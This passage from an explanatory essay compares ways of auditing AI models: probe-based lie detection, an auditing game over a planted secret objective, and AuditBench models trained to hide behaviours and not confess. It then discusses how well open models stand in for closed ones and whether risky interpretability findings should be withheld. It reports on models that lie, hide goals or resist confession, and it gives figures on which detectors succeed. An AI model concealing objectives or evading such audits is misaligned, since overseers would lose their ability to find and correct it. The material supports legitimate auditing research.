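For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models: Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. In each transcript, a user asked whether a simple statement was true, and in some, the model had been instructed to deceive the user. Llama, for example, claimed that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a type of food. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and misjudged a statement it normally judged correctly.

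The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions. These scores are averages across the four models for the largest probe.

| What the auditor has | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and log-probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Text, log-probabilities and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Text, log-probabilities and six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

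An auditor with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers. Having both the layer and the larger set of transcripts was much better than having either alone. A detector that scores 0.90 ranks 10 pairs in 100 in the wrong order, while one that scores 0.98 ranks 2 in the wrong order. The useful layer was the one nearest the output, and the other five together added less than 0.02 to the score. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

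The comparison is unfair to the auditor who lacked access to the hidden layers. Her probe received a compressed count of the tokens without their order, so it couldn't read the text as a person would. Whether a reply counted as a lie depended on its factual accuracy, so a person with an atlas could have caught Llama's lie about Bishkek without access to the model. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might do better with the same resources. They also cite work by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim in which deception probes on internals only weakly outperformed black-box methods.

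The experiment also understates how much information one layer contains. To keep the probes small, Goyal and colleagues compressed each layer's thousands of activations to 256 numbers. An ordinary logistic regression fitted to the uncompressed layer nearest the output, along with the text and log-probabilities, scored at least 0.99 on all four models with 3,000 transcripts. However, the activations came from running the whole transcript, including instructions that the probe never received directly, so the probe could have been detecting the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself.

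### More queries or one hidden layer

Suppose the exam board hires an auditor to build a lie detector for a vendor's model. She has 100 labelled transcripts with log-probabilities. The vendor will either let her collect 2,900 more or give her the activations of one hidden layer for the 100 she already has. The experiment gives scores for both choices on each of the four models.

| Model | Where she starts | With 2,900 more transcripts | With one hidden layer |
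|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.691 | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma | 0.788 | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen | 0.701 | 0.884 | 0.983 |

On average, the hidden layer does better than the extra transcripts, but only because of Qwen. Without Qwen, the two are nearly the same, with the transcripts averaging 0.910 and the hidden layer 0.905. On Mistral, the transcripts are clearly better.

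If the auditor doesn't know which of these models the vendor's resembles, the layer is the safer choice. She can lose at most 0.034 by choosing it, on Mistral, compared with 0.099 by choosing the transcripts, on Qwen. The layer also saves work, since labeling 2,900 transcripts, at two minutes each, would take her about 97 hours.

The amount of extra data needed to make up for not having the layer varies by model. On Mistral, 180 transcripts with the layer are about as good as 3,000 without it, which is about a 17-fold difference. On Gemma the difference is about 30-fold. On Llama and Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without the layer did worse than 100 with it. A regulator who based an access standard on Gemma could therefore set one that is badly wrong for Qwen.

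### Lies of a kind the auditor hasn't seen

The auditor in this example knows what kind of lie she is looking for and has examples of it. Goyal and colleagues also tested their probes, without retraining them, on lies that arose in other ways. In one set, a user announced a harmful purpose and the model denied knowing something it knew. In another, the model changed its answer to a multiple-choice question from the one it gave when nobody mentioned harm. In a third, the model claimed a personality opposite to the one it normally described.

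With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on the new kinds, which is closer to guessing than to the original score.

Probes with more access sometimes scored lower. On the multiple-choice lies, Llama's probe scored 0.57 with text and log-probabilities and 0.49 with all the hidden layers, and Mistral's fell from 0.56 to 0.47. Goyal and colleagues suggest that log-probabilities describe a model's confidence in a way that carries over between kinds of lie, whereas hidden layers contain a lot of detail that can lead a probe to misclassify statements as lies. If the probes had partly learned to detect an instruction to deceive, that would not have helped them on the multiple-choice set, which contained no such instruction.

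But access to internals often helped with unfamiliar lies too. On denials of knowledge, Qwen's probe improved from 0.63 with text alone to 0.87 with full access, and Mistral's from 0.41 to 0.68. On false claims about personality, Llama's improved from 0.73 to 0.81.

Increasing the training data from 100 transcripts to 3,000 improved every probe on familiar lies, but reduced the average score on new ones by 0.015 to 0.028 for every probe with hidden layers. The extra transcripts were all of the same kind, and the later ones mostly repeated statements that the probe had already trained on. An auditor offered thousands more examples of one kind of lie should probably ask for a few hundred examples of several kinds instead.

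### Searching for a planted objective

An auditor often doesn't know what she is looking for, so she has no labelled examples. In 2025 Anthropic tested this situation with an auditing game. It trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret, then challenged teams of researchers to find the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed.

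The game that people cite as evidence for access to internals varied access to both the weights and the training data, so the winning team could have succeeded because of either one or the combination. This matters because a company could grant either kind of access without the other.

A later experiment helps separate the effects of the two kinds of access. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game. Unlike people, agents can start again without remembering the answer, so researchers can take tools away and see how often the agents still win. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning, so a company that released only the weights would have withheld data the auditor needed.

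More attempts also helped. A single agent found the objective 13 per cent of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent with the same access. Running many agents is much closer to what people usually mean by computing power than the size of a probe is. But Anthropic developed and tested the agents on the same game, so the percentages may overstate their ability.

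A single game tests only one hidden objective, which might suit a particular tool. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

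With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tools were black-box. In one, a second model wrote varied text fragments for the test model to continue outside the usual chat format, which raised success to 58.0 per cent. In another, the second model wrote the openings of the test model's replies and the test model completed them, which raised success to 51.6 per cent. Neither method helped much when the agent had to write its own prompts, so the improvement came largely from trying more and better inputs.

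White-box tools helped less. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but made little difference on models that had learned from conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model, and steering with a direction meant to make the model honest reduced overall success to 22.3 per cent.

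This seems to contradict the auditing game, where interpretability tools were key. The difference may come from how the models learned. Sheshadri and colleagues got the idea of training on documents from the auditing game, so the game's model was probably of the kind that is easier for interpretability tools. AuditBench also didn't include a tool for searching the training data, so it didn't test the half of the earlier result that depended on one.

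The agent was part of the problem too. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but the agent didn't use them enough, couldn't pick out the useful results or didn't understand them. A more capable agent or a human expert might learn more from the same activations. For now, the result is a reason not to assume that an auditor with more access will find more.

In all these tests, the researchers had to plant the behaviour themselves to know whether the auditor was right. A behaviour that emerges by accident in a much larger model could leave different traces, and the tests can't show whether those would be easier to find from the inside or the outside.

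### What an auditor should ask for

Brundage and colleagues propose that an auditor's access should be proportional to the audit's scope and to how confident people want to be in its conclusions. The experiments support this better than they support requiring the same level of access for every audit. An auditor who wants to measure a fairness gap should use her bargaining power to get queries. An auditor who has to rule out serious deception by the company itself can't rely on the company's answers alone. Brundage and colleagues reserve that task for their highest level of assurance, which they don't think is feasible yet.

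In an open-ended search, some of the most useful permissions don't involve internals. The best tools in AuditBench require the auditor to write the start of the model's reply or use the model outside its chat format, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. A company that refuses to show its model's activations could still allow both. It could also grant enough time and queries to use these tools, which outsiders don't always get. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had six days and couldn't query the main model involved.

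Companies could also help determine how much access to internals adds to an inspection. The method Goyal and colleagues used requires seeing every layer of a model and knowing the right answers. Outsiders can meet those conditions only with open models, but a company could run the same experiment on its closed ones. A company that wants to offer auditors more queries instead of access to a hidden layer could publish how many queries it takes to make up for not seeing that layer.

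## Whether open models can stand in for closed ones

Interpretability researchers can already do anything inside an open-weight model that they might want to do inside a closed one. A company that prefers to keep its activations private can therefore argue that nobody outside needs them. Models from different companies have similar architectures and learn from much of the same text, so a researcher who wants to know how language models represent truth can download and study Qwen, much as biologists learned a lot about human genes from fruit flies.

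Open models can stand in for closed ones only if findings transfer, meaning that what a researcher learns about the open model is also true of the closed one. Suppose a researcher wants to know why the exam board's closed model rejected "carne", and downloads an open model to investigate. The open model will probably answer Yes, in which case it doesn't have the fault and she has nothing to study. If it answers No, she may find out why, but the closed model could have made the same mistake for a different reason.

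### Measuring transfer through an API

Outside researchers can't inspect a closed model's internals, so they have difficulty testing whether a finding from an open model transfers to it. In the Meta paper *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) partly get around this by using log-probabilities, which reveal a little about a model's internal state.

A model's last layer produces a list of numbers, z, from which the model calculates the score of every possible next token. Each token t has its own fixed list of numbers, uₜ, among the model's weights. To get the token's logit, the model multiplies the matching entries of z and uₜ and adds up the results, which mathematicians write as z · uₜ. The log-probability is then:

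log P(t) = z · uₜ − C

C is the logarithm of the sum of *e* raised to every logit in the vocabulary. An outsider who sees only a few log-probabilities can't calculate C, so she can't recover the logits. But C is the same for every token, so it disappears when she subtracts one log-probability from another:

log P(Yes) − log P(No) = z · (u_Yes − u_No) = z · v

This difference is the log-odds of Yes. The direction v runs from No to Yes, and the log-odds equal the projection of z onto v (how far z extends in that direction) times the fixed length of v.

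A tiny marking model might have z = (1, 2), u_Yes = (0, 1) and u_No = (1, 1). The logits are then 2 for Yes and 3 for No, as in the "carne" example. The direction v is (−1, 0), which has length 1, and z · v is −1. An outsider who has only the log-probabilities, −1.31 and −0.31, subtracts them and also gets −1. She has learned the first coordinate of z but nothing about the second, which could be any number without changing her result. In a real model z has thousands of coordinates, and the log-odds still measure it along only one direction.

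### Same answer, different reasons

Chlenski and colleagues define several ways an open model might be a good surrogate, or stand-in, for a closed one. Prediction fidelity is how well the two models' log-odds agree across a set of questions. Attribution fidelity is how well the models agree on which parts of the prompt mattered. Mechanistic fidelity compares the models' internal computations, so it requires access to both.

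To measure each sentence's attribution, the researchers removed that sentence alone from the prompt, ran the model again and subtracted the new log-odds from the old. For example, a passage might read: "The restaurant specialises in carne. Its most popular dish is steak." Asked whether the restaurant serves meat, two models both answer Yes with log-odds of 2. Without the sentence about carne, model A's log-odds fall to 0.4 and model B's to 1.9. Without the sentence about steak, A's fall to 1.9 and B's to 0.4. The models give the same answer with the same log-odds, but a researcher who studied B as a stand-in for A would wrongly conclude that A hardly used the word "carne".

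The main experiment used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 short passages, each with a true-or-false question. The researchers removed one sentence at a time from each prompt, including its instructions, to produce 27,516 shortened prompts. They ran five open models themselves, the largest with 14 billion parameters, and reached six others through APIs. Three of those six, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, are closed in the usual sense. The other three are large Llama models with public weights, and the team treated at least two of them as closed because it lacked the capacity to run them.

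The table gives the median r² across pairs of models. An r² of 0.4 means a straight-line fit to one model's numbers explains 40 per cent of the variation in the other's.

| What the researchers compared | Two open models | An open and a "closed" model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer (prediction) | 0.650 | 0.669 |
| Effect of removing each sentence (attribution) | 0.399 | 0.404 |
| Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 | Needs internals |
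| Distance z moves when a sentence goes | 0.843 | Needs internals |
| How closely that movement lines up with v | 0.201 | Needs internals |
| One model's attention with the other's attributions | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Open models predicted the "closed" ones about as well as they predicted each other. This suggests that any model is an imperfect guide to any other, whether or not either is closed. Closely related models are better guides to each other. Two 70-billion-parameter Llama models from successive versions reached 0.956 for predictions and 0.826 for attributions.

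The median r² between the attribution scores of all pairs of the eleven models was 0.451. When the researchers shuffled the attributions, which shows what the worst possible result would look like, r² was 0.175. When they repeated the same measurements, which shows the best, it was at least 0.913. The median was therefore a little over a third of the way from worst to best. It fell to 0.168 when the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, although the models' predictions agreed as well as before.

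The attention results suggest caution about using internal evidence to judge whether models work alike. Two open models had nearly identical attention patterns, but an open model's attention was almost no help in predicting which sentences affected a closed model's answer. The test itself may explain part of this, because attention is never negative, whereas a sentence can push a model towards Yes or No. But the rows about z suggest that the problem is real. Removing a sentence moves both models' internal states by similar amounts, but often in different directions relative to the answer.

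### How much the models really disagree

Chlenski and colleagues say in summary that models often agree on the answer but disagree on why. Their further analysis makes this contrast much weaker.

On BoolQ, an instruction-tuned model's log-odds tend to fall into two clusters, one for true statements and one for false ones. Two models that sort the questions into the same clusters will have a high r² even if, within each cluster, one model's confidence is a poor predictor of the other's. This doesn't inflate the r² for attributions, because subtracting the log-odds before and after a deletion cancels out the difference between the clusters. The researchers therefore separated the questions by their correct answer and recalculated the medians.

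| Questions included | Prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

When both models are right, they match more closely on which sentences mattered than on confidence. The last two rows exaggerate this difference, since keeping only correct answers also narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower r². Still, most of the change across the table is in how well the predictions match. The match on which sentences mattered is mediocre throughout and doesn't drop sharply in the narrower comparisons.

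A stand-in with a mediocre average can also work well on some prompts. Qwen 2.5 14B was the best open surrogate for GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82 per cent of the time. Chance would give 29 per cent, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question gave 63 per cent. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right only 47 per cent of the time. A researcher can measure how strongly a sentence supports Qwen's answer without access to GPT-4o, so she can tell in advance which explanations are more likely to transfer. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict this.

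The study covers only questions with a few fixed answers, and deleting a sentence from a prompt shows what a model relied on but not how the model used it. The study also left out the Claude and GPT-5 families, because their APIs don't give users log-probabilities. Estimating these by asking each question repeatedly would take more than 27 million queries at a thousand tries per shortened prompt, and a model that is 99.9 per cent sure gives its less likely answer only about once in a thousand tries. Outsiders therefore can't practically run even this modest test of how well an open model stands in for some of the models people most want to understand.

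### Carrying a direction from one model to another

Results are much better when researchers have access to the internals of both models. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 11 open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each pair, they ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitted a linear map that predicts the second model's activations from the first's. They then found a useful direction in the first model, applied the map to it and tested the result in the second.

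One such direction picks out correct answers. The researchers computed it from 50 labelled questions by averaging the difference between the activations for the right answer and the wrong ones. They then used it to choose among the possible answers to new questions. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B's own direction raised the model's accuracy from 34 to 78 per cent. A direction from another model that raised it to 77 per cent would recover 43 of the 44 points, or 98 per cent of the gain.

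The share of the gain that survived depended on the prompts used to fit the map. With 5,400 ordinary questions, the map preserved an average of 77 per cent of the gain on TruthfulQA and 16 per cent on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, though the ARC figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. After the researchers added unlabelled questions paired with possible answers, the averages rose to 98 and 88 per cent. A map fitted only to arithmetic problems recovered 15 per cent on TruthfulQA and made the ARC results worse than using no direction. The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, but without answers, and the direction has to be applied to a question and an answer together.

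A probe that distinguishes positive from negative film reviews transferred just as well. When the prompts included reviews, its accuracy averaged 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.5 per cent for each model's own probe, while random directions did no better than chance.

This is good evidence that open models share at least some of their internal organisation, and it would be surprising if closed models were completely different. But it doesn't suggest that outsiders can do without access, because fitting a map still takes activations from both models, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that "API-only models do not provide" them. The maps mostly save the work of labelling examples.

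Open models might also reduce how much a company has to share. Adding ten unlabelled reviews to the ordinary questions brought the sentiment probe within four percentage points of the model's own probe. For a simple direction like this one, a company would have to share activations but not weights. Nobody has shown that this works for the features of a sparse autoencoder or the steps in an attribution graph. The study also didn't try steering with either the correctness direction or the sentiment probe.

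### What is likely to transfer

Models may also be more alike in how they process a question than in how they answer it. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared open models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

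On this evidence, a finding about how models represent Spanish words should transfer better than a finding about how they choose between Yes and No. However, two models can apparently get a high CKA score just by having similar architectures. In a separate comparison, untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 with each other, while trained models scored 0.612. The drop after the decision is therefore more informative than the agreement before it.

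Chlenski and colleagues found that agreement on log-odds rose in the second half of the layers when measured along the direction from "false" to "true". For unrelated pairs of words, such as "fun" and "new", agreement fell with depth. The first result seems to contradict the previous study, but the two are compatible if models come to agree on the answer in their later layers while the rest of their internal state diverges. In that case, two models giving the same answer is poor evidence that they computed it the same way.

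### Open weights and open training

Even when an open-weight model is the right one to study, its weights may not be enough. In its July 2026 statement, Ai2 argues that some research needs the training data and checkpoints of a fully open model, such as its own Olmo.

Ai2 gives other examples besides the study of reworded benchmark questions. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins used Olmo's weights, activations and training data to study demographic bias in clinical uses. They also checked whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it actually relies on. Another team, which included researchers at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, used Olmo 3 with infini-gram, Ai2's tool for searching very large collections of text, to study how models reason about drug names.

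Researchers need a model's training data as well as its weights to check some claims about it, such as its knowledge cutoff. A researcher with only the weights can ask the model about recent events and see where it starts to fail. If it fails on events from March, she would have to count the articles about March in the training data to tell whether the data stopped in February or contained too few for the model to learn from.

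Ai2 calls full openness "essential" in all its examples, which is probably too strong for demographic bias. A researcher can measure that bias from a model's answers, and needs the training data only to trace where it came from. Ai2 also has an interest in the value of fully open models, since it makes them. Few other developers do. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that a September 2026 survey by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, counted 16 notable open releases. None supplied the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative requires to call a model open source.

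### Tools that anyone can use

Companies with closed models have also released tools for studying open ones. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a collection of sparse autoencoders that the company trained on its open-weight Gemma models, so other researchers can examine the models' features without paying to train their own autoencoders. Anthropic's circuit-tracing library draws attribution graphs for open-weight models, including small versions of Gemma and Llama. Chlenski and colleagues have published the code for their fidelity tests, which anyone can run on another pair of models if both provide log-probabilities.

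These releases are useful, particularly to students and small teams, but they provide methods more than knowledge of the closed models. A student can use Anthropic's library to check whether Gemma uses "Texas" as an intermediate step between "Dallas" and "Austin", but she would need Claude's weights to check Anthropic's graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku doing the same. Ready-made tools probably also draw researchers towards the few models that have them, and even if many groups confirm a finding on Gemma, that doesn't show it holds for other models.

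### How far behind the open models are

A stand-in also has to be capable of the behaviour that someone wants to study. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of several tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

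Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The gap is larger on some skills. GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, is six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the gap at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

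Benchmarks may overstate how well open models compare with closed ones. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), closed models tend to be more robust than open models with similar scores, and current tests miss some of the closed models' advantages. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

The practical gap is much larger for interpretability, because a researcher usually has to run the model herself. An ordinary API gives her no more access to activations for an open model than for a closed one. Kimi K3, an earlier version of the current leader, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's recommended setup for it needs at least 64 processors. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits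 on one processor scored 23 points below. All 11 models in Armstrong and colleagues' November 2026 study came out in 2024, so much of the published evidence on transfer comes from models about two years behind the best closed ones.

For many research questions, the delay between closed models and comparable open ones hardly matters. Someone who wants to know whether models represent truth as a direction, or whether a new kind of autoencoder works, can learn a lot from an open model released in 2024. The delay matters more for behaviour that only the most capable models show. In July, Mozilla reported that closed models still led in reasoning, finding information in long documents and complex tasks with many steps, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Researchers who want to know how a model plans such a task, or whether it hides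 something along the way, may have no open model that can do the task well enough.

In April 2026, for example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Going by Epoch's estimate of the gap between open and closed models, outsiders who wanted to know what had changed inside those two would have waited about half a year for an open model of similar ability, and that model might have acquired the ability in a different way.

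Other questions are about one particular model, and a stand-in wouldn't help with those even if open models were as capable as closed ones. In Finke and Casper's experiment, DeepSeek's models and xAI's both favoured their own makers. Someone could use DeepSeek's public weights to find the cause of its models' bias, but the bias in xAI's models might have a different cause.

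## When publishing findings could do harm

Anyone who studies an open model can publish what they learn. Some people who work on AI safety think researchers should sometimes withhold their findings, because a finding that explains one model may also show people how to build a more capable one. This concern is separate from trade secrets and model theft, which harm the developer, and it applies equally to students with no commercial interest in their work.

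### The argument for restraint

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan each discussed versions of the following argument.

1. Understanding how a model works suggests ways to improve it.
2. Publishing a finding gives it to everyone who is building more capable models.
3. Researchers can get most of the safety benefit by sharing the finding with fewer people.
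4. So researchers should keep some findings private.

The argument also assumes that it is bad for AI to become more capable sooner. Mckernon and Shovelain (2023) state this assumption openly in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*. They think sufficiently powerful AI will threaten humanity's existence, so anything that speeds up its development adds to the danger. Someone who doesn't share that fear has little reason to withhold a finding just because it might improve a model.

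Understanding models plausibly helps people improve them, since engineers usually find a machine easier to improve once they know how it works. A finding might suggest a better design, or just help a company work out sooner why a training run went wrong. But good examples are scarce. Mckernon and Shovelain cite Google DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which showed how model size and training data should grow together and led to a better model. That work isn't interpretability, because DeepMind trained models of many sizes and compared their results without examining their internals.

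Wide publication matters because far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe. A commenter on the forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* thinks this makes interpretability research harmful on balance, because any advance can serve either purpose and capability work is also easier. Another commenter replied that the conclusion doesn't follow. If capability researchers already have 50 promising ideas and only enough processors to test ten, one more idea helps them very little. But if safety researchers have no reliable way to detect deception, finding one could help them a great deal.

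Soares proposed limiting who sees findings by setting up a network across several organisations, whose members would share findings freely with each other and commit not to use them to make AI more capable. He didn't call for immediate secrecy, because he guessed in 2023 that the field was not close to findings that would significantly improve capabilities, and he thought secrecy would slow the field's growth. But he expected that if interpretability became good enough to make a real difference to safety, researchers would find serious capability improvements first, and would need to be working in private by then. He also thought that people who want AI researchers to keep quiet should start with those whose work directly makes models more capable.

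Hobbhahn and Chan preferred to decide case by case whether to publish, and to show riskier work to a few trusted people first. It isn't clear how either arrangement would work between organisations. One supporter of closed research, when asked about this, said he mostly meant keeping findings within a single research group.

### Induction heads

The best-known test of the argument is Hungry Hungry Hippos, or H3, a language-model design from December 2022. Its designers drew on research into induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

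Suppose a prompt contains the tokens "carne meat queso cheese carne". A head in an earlier layer attaches to each token a record of the one before it, so "meat" carries a record of "carne". At the final "carne", the induction head attends to "meat" because of that record and raises its logit. The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, including made-up words that never appeared in training.

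Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model's tendency to predict text better the more of it the model has already processed. They followed 34 models through training and found that induction heads formed at the same point that in-context learning suddenly improved. In small models, switching off the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models they had only correlations, and they called their overall case indirect.

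### What the designers of H3 borrowed

Most language models are transformers, which rely on attention. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. A state space model avoids this by keeping a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updating it at every token:

xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ

Here u is the input, x is the state and y is the output. The model learns A, B, C and D during training, then uses the same values for every token. The computation needed grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but these models had been worse than transformers at language.

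To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022) gave small models two tests that Olsson and colleagues had connected to in-context learning. In the induction test, a special token appears in the middle of a string and again at the end, and the model has to name the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model is given a series of pairs, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", and has to answer "2" when then given "a".

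The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and also gives the perplexity of larger versions of the same designs on web text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Design | Induction test | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
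| S4D (state space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | Not given |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | Already uses attention |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older state space models were bad at remembering what followed a particular token and at comparing tokens that were far apart. They designed the H3 layer to do both. For each token, it calculates three lists of numbers, Q, K and V, and combines them like this:

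Q × diagonal(shift(K) × V)

"Shift" and "diagonal" are two state space models, and × multiplies matching entries. In the "carne" prompt, the shift model keeps the previous token. When the layer reaches "meat", the shift model's output indicates "carne", so the inner multiplication passes "meat" to the diagonal model, which stores it. The outer multiplication outputs "meat" only when the current token is "carne" again. The layer does much the same job as an induction head, without attention.

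The research on induction heads gave the designers a reason to think that these small tests measured something important about language, and they learned from the tests what to fix.

### Whether the design mattered later

Without any attention, the H3 layer came within 0.4 points of the transformer's perplexity, while Gated State Spaces was 3.4 points behind. But when Fu and colleagues put two attention layers into each design, H3's lead over Gated State Spaces fell from 3.0 points to 0.2, presumably because the attention layers could handle recall themselves. Another large part of the paper was FlashConv, a method for running state space models faster on existing processors. It came from hardware engineering and had nothing to do with induction heads.

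*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* described this type of architecture as unlikely to become the state of the art. One commenter added that they knew of no capability gain credited to interpretability that had lasted as models grew.

That reassurance now looks too strong. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) combined H3's design with a standard part of the transformer into a new layer, motivated partly by the induction test. Their main change was to let B, C and the size of each update depend on the current token, so the layer can store some tokens and ignore others.

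Some very large models now include Mamba layers. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model that combines them with attention and has 550 billion parameters, about 200 times as many as the largest H3 model. NVIDIA says in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) that it combines the two for a better trade-off between accuracy and speed. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a smaller model in the family generates text up to 2.2 times as fast as GPT-OSS-120B and up to 7.5 times as fast as Qwen3.5-122B. These are NVIDIA's own figures, and other features of the model contribute to the speed.

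It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the research on induction heads. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes H3 as the last and most successful attempt of its kind before Mamba replaced H3's fixed construction. Fu and colleagues also credit associative recall to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others, so a very similar test had been public for six years. If Anthropic had kept the induction-heads paper private, someone might well have found the same weakness a little later.

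The case shows how quickly a finding can spread. Olsson and colleagues published theirs in March 2022, and by December other people had designed a new kind of layer around it. The case is much weaker evidence that secrecy would have made a lasting difference.

### Track records and the cost of secrecy

Opponents of secrecy often point out that interpretability has produced very few capability gains. Mamba weakens this argument but doesn't refute it, because most progress in AI has come from larger models and from trial and error.

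The small number of known harms from interpretability research is less reassuring if the known benefits are just as few. One commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* observed that interpretability had done as little for safety as for capabilities. If both effects are small because the tools are weak, better tools could increase both. The most important findings are also rare. If one finding in a hundred could do serious harm, a researcher who publishes 20 has about an 82 per cent chance of publishing none of the harmful ones, so a harmless record is weak evidence that her next paper will be safe.

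The harm from secrecy is more certain than the harm from publishing. Software tools improve when many people use them, report problems and fix them, and a closed group has fewer people to do this. The field has also been very small, so it has had few contributors to spare. Another commenter thought junior researchers worry far too much about publishing something harmful, because their first piece of work is very unlikely to have any effect, good or bad.

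Neel Nanda and Stephen Casper both suggested in 2023 that researchers should usually consider the danger of publishing before starting a project. If the findings would be too dangerous to publish, it is often better not to do the project. This avoids having to keep secrets, though researchers can't always predict what they will find.

A company can use a finding it doesn't publish, so it withholds the finding only from its rivals, while an academic who doesn't publish withholds it from every developer. Anthropic, for example, publishes a lot of interpretability research and builds some of the most capable models, so its engineers could use an unpublished finding. Not publishing would slow AI development only if the company also refrained from using what it knew. Soares's network would require that commitment, but outsiders would have trouble checking whether a company had kept it. A company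 could also describe ordinary commercial secrecy as caution.

Mckernon and Shovelain consider whether cautious people would make things worse by leaving the field, because companies might continue the work less carefully. They suspect the effect would be small, since commercial researchers vastly outnumber safety researchers. That may be true of AI in general, but interpretability is a small field, so a few departures could matter.

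### Interpretability as a design tool

The argument for restraint is stronger if companies use interpretability to build models as well as to study them, as some now say they do. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announces a $150 million investment in the company, presents "intentional design" as one of two main aims. Goodfire complains that developers train a model by feeding it data and watching a few measurements, mostly without knowing what changes inside or why. It wants to use the model's internals to give more precise feedback during training, including which parts of a response were right and what the model should learn from them.

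Goodfire says it has already used interpretability in reinforcement learning to halve a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). The announcement is partly an advertisement, and it gives too little detail for a reader to check the result. But it is direct evidence of what the company is trying to do, and investors have funded that effort.

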